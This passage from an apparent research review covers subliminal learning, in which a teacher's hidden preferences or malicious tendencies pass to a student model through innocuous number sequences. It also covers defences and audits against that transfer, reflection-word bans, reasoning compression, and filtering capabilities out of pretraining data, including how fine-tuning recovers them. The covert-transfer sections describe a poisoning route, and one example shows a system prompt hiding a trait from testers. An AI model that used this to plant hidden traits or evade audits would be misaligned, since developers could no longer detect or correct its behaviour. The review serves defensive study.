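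A fixed shift could also explain why divergence tokens are sparse. As with RLVR, a small change in logits at every position changes the model's top choice only where two tokens already had similar probabilities, such as 0.52 and 0.48. If this explanation is right, divergence tokens need not differ from other tokens in any other way.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested why demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples. The teacher's trait was a known steering vector, so the researchers could measure how accurately the student recovered it. When the student trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, a few hundred examples were enough for almost perfect recovery. When it trained on sampled tokens, recovery was much less accurate even after tens of thousands of examples. The small dataset already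 contained the trait, but each sampled token was a noisy record of the teacher's probabilities.

### The preference gap

Liu and colleagues measure how strongly a response r to a prompt x reflects a trait by its preference gap:

G = log P(r | biased system prompt, x) − average of log P(r | neutral system prompt, x),

where the average covers several neutral prompts. The gap is a sum over tokens. In an invented ten-token response with one neutral prompt, suppose eight tokens are equally probable under both prompts. A 7 has probability 0.30 under the owl prompt and 0.15 under the neutral one, which contributes ln 2 = 0.69. A 4 has probabilities of 0.18 and 0.20, which contributes −0.11. The total gap is 0.59, or 0.059 per token. Without the signs the contributions add up to 0.80, and the 7 alone accounts for 87% of that.

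Averaged over the biased teacher's own responses, the gap equals an average KL divergence between the biased and neutral distributions, so it can't be negative, but it can be tiny. In 40,000 sequences from a Qwen teacher prompted to love owls, the average gap between the owl prompt and prompts for other animals was 0.006 nats per token. That is 0.23 nats for a sequence of 38 tokens, which makes a typical sequence only about 1.26 times as probable under the owl prompt as under another animal's prompt. A single sequence is therefore not enough to identify the teacher reliably, but the gaps in 10,000 sequences add up to about 2,300 nats.

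Liu and colleagues then measured how the gap is distributed within a sequence. The five tokens with the largest absolute gaps accounted for an average of 71% of a sequence's total absolute gap across 7,404 sequences from a malicious teacher, and 67% across 7,288 sequences from an owl-loving one. They think this concentration explains why divergence tokens are sparse.

Some of this concentration would occur anyway, because commas and spaces are nearly certain under any prompt and the five tokens are by definition those with the largest gaps. If 23 of 38 tokens were digits and their gaps followed a bell curve, the top five would account for almost half of the total. The measure also counts tokens that point away from the trait. The analysis doesn't test whether the five are divergence tokens or what happens when they are left out of training.

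A separate experiment supports the link between the gap and behaviour. The researchers sorted Qwen sequences by their owl gap per token, divided them into six equal groups and trained one student on each. Students trained on the two groups with the highest gaps had owl preferences of about 16%, while the other four students had less than 1%. According to the paper's list of data sources, a cat-loving teacher wrote these sequences, so selecting data can create a preference absent from the teacher's prompt.

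### Limiting the drift during training

Liu and colleagues propose a control that limits how far the student moves towards the trait without changing the training tokens. Before training, they build a set of questions with fixed answers that do or don't express the trait. They compute a single number for the student's drift from the log-probabilities of these answers. They measure this number again every five updates and add a penalty if it leaves a narrow range around its starting value. The table shows the percentage of Qwen's answers that expressed each trait, averaged over three training runs.

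| Trait | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.7 |
| Cat | 1.7 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Dog | 10.3 | 28.9 | 13.6 |
| Tiger | 7.9 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| Whale | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.3 |
| Malicious answers | 0.0 | 29.5 | 6.4 |

Accuracy on the number task fell by at most 0.14 points. A general KL penalty lowered malicious answers to 3.6%, but accuracy fell by 12.3 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corridor reduced owl answers from 17.8% to 0.6%, while accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.3 points in the animal experiments. The other traits had barely transferred to Llama even without the corridor.

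The size of the benefit is uncertain because the results of ordinary fine-tuning varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points for owls and 29.7 for whales. In another set of runs, dog answers were more common with the corridor (13.1%) than without it (8.7%).

### Masking when the trait is unknown

A developer who suspects a preference for owls can compare an owl prompt with other prompts and mask the tokens where they lead to different predictions. Without a suspected trait, there is no obvious set of prompts to compare. The developer could instead mask every token that the unbiased model would not have ranked first. That might work for greedily decoded text from a known model, but it would remove most of the digits in sampled number sequences. When ten digits are about equally likely, even an unbiased model rarely samples the one it ranks first.

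Masking could also defeat the purpose of the training. Developers usually train a student on a teacher's output because the teacher does something better. The student can learn that skill from the tokens where the two models disagree, so masking those tokens would keep it from learning the skill as well as any hidden trait.

The corridor also requires a named trait, though perhaps not the exact one. When the researchers shuffled the animal labels in their questions, owl answers still fell from 15.4% to 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for the correct labels. Constraining an unrelated direction only reduced them to 13.0%. Questions about animals in general may therefore block an unexpected favourite animal, but they are unlikely to block malicious behaviour.

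Another option is to examine the student after training. Madl's software does this without the teacher, by comparing the student with its base model and flagging tokens that have become unusually probable. It can detect a preference for a particular name, but none of the four audits he tried detected the tendency to agree with the user.

### Paraphrases and other small changes

Whether paraphrasing stops the transfer depends on what is paraphrased and who paraphrases it. Gisler and colleagues note that Schrodi and colleagues reduced the transfer by rewording the student's task prompts so that they no longer matched the teacher's.

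Gisler and colleagues had the biased teacher paraphrase given sentences and filtered the results strictly for faithfulness. GPT-4.1 nano students trained on 10,000 paraphrases of sentences unrelated to animals preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were below 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The preference still transferred when the sentences insulted the animal, with increases of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles.

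These paraphrases came from the biased model, so they don't test paraphrasing as a defence. If an unbiased model rewrote the biased text, it would choose many of the tokens itself, and the divergence-token account predicts a weaker effect. The evidence for that account comes from number sequences, and Gisler and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether it explains transfer through prose.

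Changes to the training method can stop the transfer. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues found transfer only with low-rank training. The strongest results come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public, so it is unclear how far this limit applies.

Changing the system prompt may hide the trait without removing it. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but in only 12.9% under an empty one, close to the 8.9% before training. A developer who tested only with the empty prompt could easily miss the preference.

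## Removing tokens from reasoning and from training data

"Pruning" tokens can mean three operations. A program can forbid certain words while a model writes. A developer can delete tokens from finished reasoning and train the model to write in the shortened style. Or a developer can exclude tokens from training, as when researchers mask divergence tokens to block a hidden trait. Developers ban words and shorten reasoning to save computation without making answers worse. They exclude tokens from training to change what the model can do, by concentrating its learning on useful text or by keeping it from learning something dangerous.

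### Words that accompany wrong answers

*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared how probable certain words were as the first word of a new paragraph in correct and incorrect traces. The traces came from AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1-32B), the average probability of "Wait" was 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones, and that of "Alternatively" was 3.7% in correct traces and 9.0% in incorrect ones. In QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, the average probability of "Alternatively" was 7.8% in correct traces and 17.8% in incorrect ones. "Therefore" was more probable in correct traces in both models.

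These figures don't show that the words cause errors, because a model may write them when it is already likely to fail. Suppose an error has lowered success probability to 0.2, and writing "Wait" raises it to 0.4. The word helps, but 60% of the traces that contain it at this point still fail. By the Bayes relation given earlier, a token that is more common in failing continuations than in successful ones lowers success probability, but this applies only to continuations of the same prefix. Hwang and colleagues compared traces with different prefixes, often from different problems.

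Problem difficulty alone could produce the whole pattern. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that two smaller DeepSeek-R1 distillations were less accurate when they wrote more words such as "wait" and "hmm", and that such words become more common as problems get harder. For example, a hypothetical model might solve 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, and begin 10% of its paragraphs with "Wait" on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, whether or not it succeeds. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, "Wait" would begin 15% of paragraphs in correct traces and 27.5% in incorrect ones. This difference is close to the one measured for R1-32B, even though "Wait" is unrelated to the hypothetical model's success on either kind of problem.

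Hwang and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. They also cut traces off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and measured the probability of the correct answer. In traces that ended correctly, this probability usually jumped at one point, and "wait" often appeared near the jump. In R1-32B, a "wait" before the jump was about four times as likely to precede a large increase as in s1.1-32B, which was fine-tuned on only about 1,000 reasoning examples. "Wait" can therefore accompany productive rethinking in one model and mostly fruitless attempts in another.

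### Forbidding the words

A program bans a word by setting the word's logit to a large negative number before the softmax. The word's probability is then divided among the remaining tokens in proportion to their own probabilities. If "Wait" has a probability of 0.6, "Let" 0.3 and "So" 0.1, banning "Wait" raises the others to 0.75 and 0.25. Unlike deleting a single cliff token, banning a word affects every position, including those where the word is harmless or useful.

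*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NoWait, a method that bans 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check", "maybe" and "now". The ban covers every vocabulary entry that contains one of these words, except for false matches, such as "Ohio" for "oh", which the researchers excluded by hand. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the ban, followed by the average number of tokens per response.

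| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (7,542 → 5,267) | 73.3 → 71.3 (14,142 → 11,907) | 66.7 → 68.0 (15,240 → 10,548) |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (6,366 → 4,524) | 70.0 → 69.3 (15,161 → 11,185) | 59.3 → 62.7 (16,257 → 12,490) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (6,424 → 5,560) | 81.3 → 83.3 (12,720 → 10,732) | 66.7 → 64.4 (14,987 → 12,930) |

Responses became 13% to 31% shorter, with no consistent change in accuracy. The researchers ran the 30 AIME problems five times, so a difference of two points is three attempts out of 150. Some of the accuracy gains may come from the length limit, because the researchers counted a response as wrong if its reasoning did not end within 32,768 tokens.

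The ban was less successful elsewhere. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which reasons about images, lost 1.8 to 7.3 points on four benchmarks. It lost the most on the benchmark where its responses shrank most, by 60%. Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B lost more on harder problems, with drops of more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distillation, since these three models learned to reason from other models' traces, while Qwen3-32B learned through reinforcement learning. But the distilled models are also smaller, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

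Hwang and colleagues banned the words associated with correct answers, the words associated with incorrect answers, or both. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across their three benchmarks.

| Model | No ban | "Correct" words banned | "Incorrect" words banned | Both banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 81.0 | 80.2 | 77.3 | 78.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 68.0 |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2 | 74.9 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

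Banning the words associated with incorrect answers lowered accuracy by 3.7 points in R1-32B and 4.6 in QwQ-32B, though it should have raised accuracy if those words caused the errors. This is a poor test of "wait" in particular, because the list for R1-32B contains "But", "In" and "If" as well as "Wait", and the list for QwQ-32B contains "The" and "This" but not "Wait". Small differences in accuracy also mean little, since a single AIME problem changes the average by 1.1 points if the benchmarks count equally and the model attempts each problem once. The study gives no response lengths for these bans, so it is unclear how much computation they saved.

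### Reflection without "wait"

A model can reconsider its work without using any of the banned words. In one example from the NoWait experiments, Qwen3-32B still discarded an invalid solution and checked the result in the original equations when the words were banned. Without the ban, it derived essentially the same algebra five times. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also found that models continued to reflect when a ban completely removed the usual words. Instructing a model to avoid the words, without banning them, sometimes made it use "wait" more often. Suppressing the words often helped more when models had more attempts at each problem, which suggests that they still had ways to reach the correct answer.

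Which words are suppressed probably matters too. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces where "wait" comes from, uses NoWait's list and a list of 35 markers from another study as baselines. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) argues that suppressing every reflection word can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy. Its method lets the model write these words and, at each one, checks whether the model has reasoned enough.

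The NoWait experiments measured accuracy and output length on problems with definite answers. They did not test whether the model can still recover from an inserted error under the ban, although von Recum and colleagues found that misleading text often triggers expressions of doubt. They also did not test whether the ban distorts ordinary writing, where words such as "but" and "now" have many uses besides reflection.

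### Compressing the reasoning

Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSkip*, shorten reasoning by deleting individual tokens from it and then fine-tuning the model on what remains. A separate small model called LLMLingua-2 decides which tokens to delete. It reads text in both directions, and its developers trained it on labels from GPT-4 that mark each token as important or not. A token's score is the probability that LLMLingua-2 gives to "important". The procedure has four steps:

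1. The model that is to be shortened solves the training problems, and the researchers keep the correct solutions.
2. LLMLingua-2 scores every token of the reasoning.
3. The researchers choose a ratio between 0.5 and 1.0 at random for each solution and keep that share of its tokens, starting with the highest scores. The final answer stays intact.
4. They fine-tune the model on the question, the ratio and the shortened solution. A user can then request a ratio along with a question.

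In one example, only "Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21" remains of a sentence saying that Marcus is five years younger than Deanna and is therefore 21. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Ratio requested | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.2 | 213 | 48.6 | 503 |
| 1.0 | 86.7 | 214 | 48.2 | 505 |
| 0.9 | 86.1 | 198 | 47.8 | 448 |
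| 0.8 | 84.3 | 170 | 47.3 | 399 |
| 0.7 | 82.5 | 150 | 46.7 | 349 |
| 0.6 | 81.1 | 129 | 42.0 | 318 |
| 0.5 | 78.2 | 113 | 40.2 | 292 |

The fine-tuned model matches the original at a ratio of 1.0, so the losses at lower ratios come from compression rather than fine-tuning. At 0.5, the model answers 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. When the original model is stopped at about half its usual length, it gets 7.0% of GSM8K answers correct. Asking it to use half as many words shortens its reasoning by only 11%, and it gets 83.7% correct.

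Part of the loss on MATH-500 arises because Xia and colleagues lowered the maximum response length in proportion to the ratio. They did this because many responses were reaching the limit. With the full limit of 1,024 tokens, the compressed model beat the original by 1.3 to 2.6 points at ratios of 0.7 to 0.9. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) reports that TokenSkip can delete tokens a model needs in order to conclude, so the model no longer stops properly. This may be why so many responses reached the limit.

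### Unimportant to whom?

LLMLingua-2 scores tokens without using the model whose reasoning it shortens. Its scores predict which tokens GPT-4 would rate as important, so the effect on the model appears only after fine-tuning. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B could be fine-tuned to omit the lowest-scoring tenth of its reasoning tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. At a ratio of 0.5, where half the tokens are kept, accuracy was 8.5 points lower than with no deletion, so some of the additional deleted tokens had contributed to its accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct depended less on such tokens. Its reasoning fell from 313 to 181 tokens, while its accuracy dropped by less than 0.4 points.

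The result also depends on how the tokens to delete are chosen. Xia and colleagues tried Selective Context, which scores each token by how improbable it is under a language model. It worked less well than LLMLingua-2, which had no special training on mathematics. Deletions chosen by GPT-4o worked better than either. When the researchers added ratios of 0.3 and 0.4 to the training data, the model followed the requested ratios less closely overall, perhaps because too much necessary information had been deleted.

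LLMLingua-2 gives low scores to connecting words such as "so" and "since", while *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found similar words at high-entropy positions and treated them as turning points in the reasoning. Both could be right, because "since" may influence which argument the model writes next but add little information once that argument is written. LLMLingua-2 scores only finished text from correct solutions, so it can't detect a word's effect on choices the model has already made. Blanking one token while keeping the later text has the same weakness.

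The model may also have used a deleted word's position for computation, as seemed to happen with "Answer:" in the prompt experiments by Bai and colleagues. Comparing TokenSkip with randomly deleting the same number of tokens would help show how much its scores contribute.

Xia and colleagues argue that compressed reasoning remains interpretable because a model can expand it into full sentences. In the example about Marcus, however, the expanded version adds algebraic equations that appear in neither the original nor the compressed text, so it is a plausible solution to the same problem rather than a record of the original reasoning. The experiments don't test whether a reader could find an error in the compressed text or whether the model can still correct its own mistakes. They also don't cover models that write long reasoning, where self-correction is most common.

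### Selective pretraining loss

Developers can select tokens during pretraining too. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, continued the pretraining of existing models on mathematical web pages but computed the loss only for some of the tokens. They first trained a reference model on a small set of high-quality text. A token's excess loss is

loss under the model in training − loss under the reference model.

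If a step in a proof has a loss of 3.0 under the model being trained and 1.0 under the reference model, its excess loss is 2.0, which suggests that the model can still learn to predict it. A random serial number might have losses of 8.0 and 7.9, an excess of only 0.1, because even the reference model can't predict it. A common word that both models predict well also has a small excess loss. The method trains on the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss and masks the others.

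With *Rho-1*'s token selection, a 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1% accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. But the reference model had learned from 0.5 billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematics, and the selection passes on some of the benefit of that text. In a different setting without high-quality reference data, the average gain was at most 3.3%. Later papers use similar methods in fine-tuning. For example, *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) uses three scores to find noisy tokens and masks them from the loss.

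### Filtering a capability out of pretraining data

The same masking can keep a model from learning a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, because their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on educational web pages.

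Finding the medical tokens took several steps:

1. The researchers started with a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a network that translates the model's hidden states into thousands of features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. They used language models to describe the features and select 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active, at four standard deviations or more above their mean.
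3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any medical feature active, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
4. They trained a much cheaper classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it on the pretraining data. It uses the hidden states of two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing.

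On web pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, while a larger general-purpose model reached 0.812. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. Both scores measure agreement with the automatic labels, which contain mistakes.

The researchers then either masked the flagged tokens from the loss, which kept them in the model's context, or replaced them with a placeholder, which removed them from it.

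### Tokens compared with whole documents

Medical text often appears in documents about something else. In the web data, 77% of pages contained at least one medical token, but only half of the tokens were medical in the pages that a document classifier flagged. Dropping whole documents therefore discards useful text and leaves medical passages in the documents that are kept. Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with token filtering at different levels of strictness. For the same loss of ability on medical text, models trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology text.

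Replacing medical tokens made the largest model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Dropping documents had the same effect as training with about 30 times less compute. The 7,000 figure is less certain than it looks because it seems to extend the trend well below the smallest model in the study. The models span a factor of only about 900 in compute, if compute grows with the square of model size, as is usual when data grows in proportion.

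Question-answering tests support the main result. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. The researchers also meant to preserve knowledge of public health and childcare, which they didn't count as medicine, but they don't report testing these separately.

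The filtered models still answered medical questions, usually wrongly. One attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The researchers therefore trained the models to refuse medical questions. Afterwards, the model with replaced tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily separate words it has learned from words it has not. It was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily set different rules for different branches of medicine.

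### How easily the capability returns

Anyone with access to a model's weights can fine-tune it on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models at the learning rate that worked fastest and measured how much medical text they needed to match the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal representations of unwanted material. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model needed 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as much after token masking and 13 times as much after replacement. The gap between masking and replacement suggests that reading medical words without predicting them still makes them easier to learn later.

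Filtering suppressed medical knowledge more strongly in larger models, but undoing it by fine-tuning took less compute relative to pretraining. That relative compute fell even more steeply with model size for RMU. Filtering also has to begin early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting it 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective.

The evidence from larger models comes from filtering documents out of the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters that resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about biological threats. *DETER* (2026) warns that stronger fine-tuning settings can substantially reduce the durability that earlier studies reported. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures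 how hard it is to recover filtered knowledge in models trained on protein sequences, another area where the same knowledge can be used for benefit or harm.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model if the missing information can be put in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Rathi and Radford cite evidence that document filtering gives little protection in that case. They also acknowledge that a classifier trained to recognize medical knowledge can miss tokens that improve medical ability without looking medical. Much larger models might learn a subject from the few passages that escape the filter, and the largest model in the token filtering experiments had 1.8 billion parameters.
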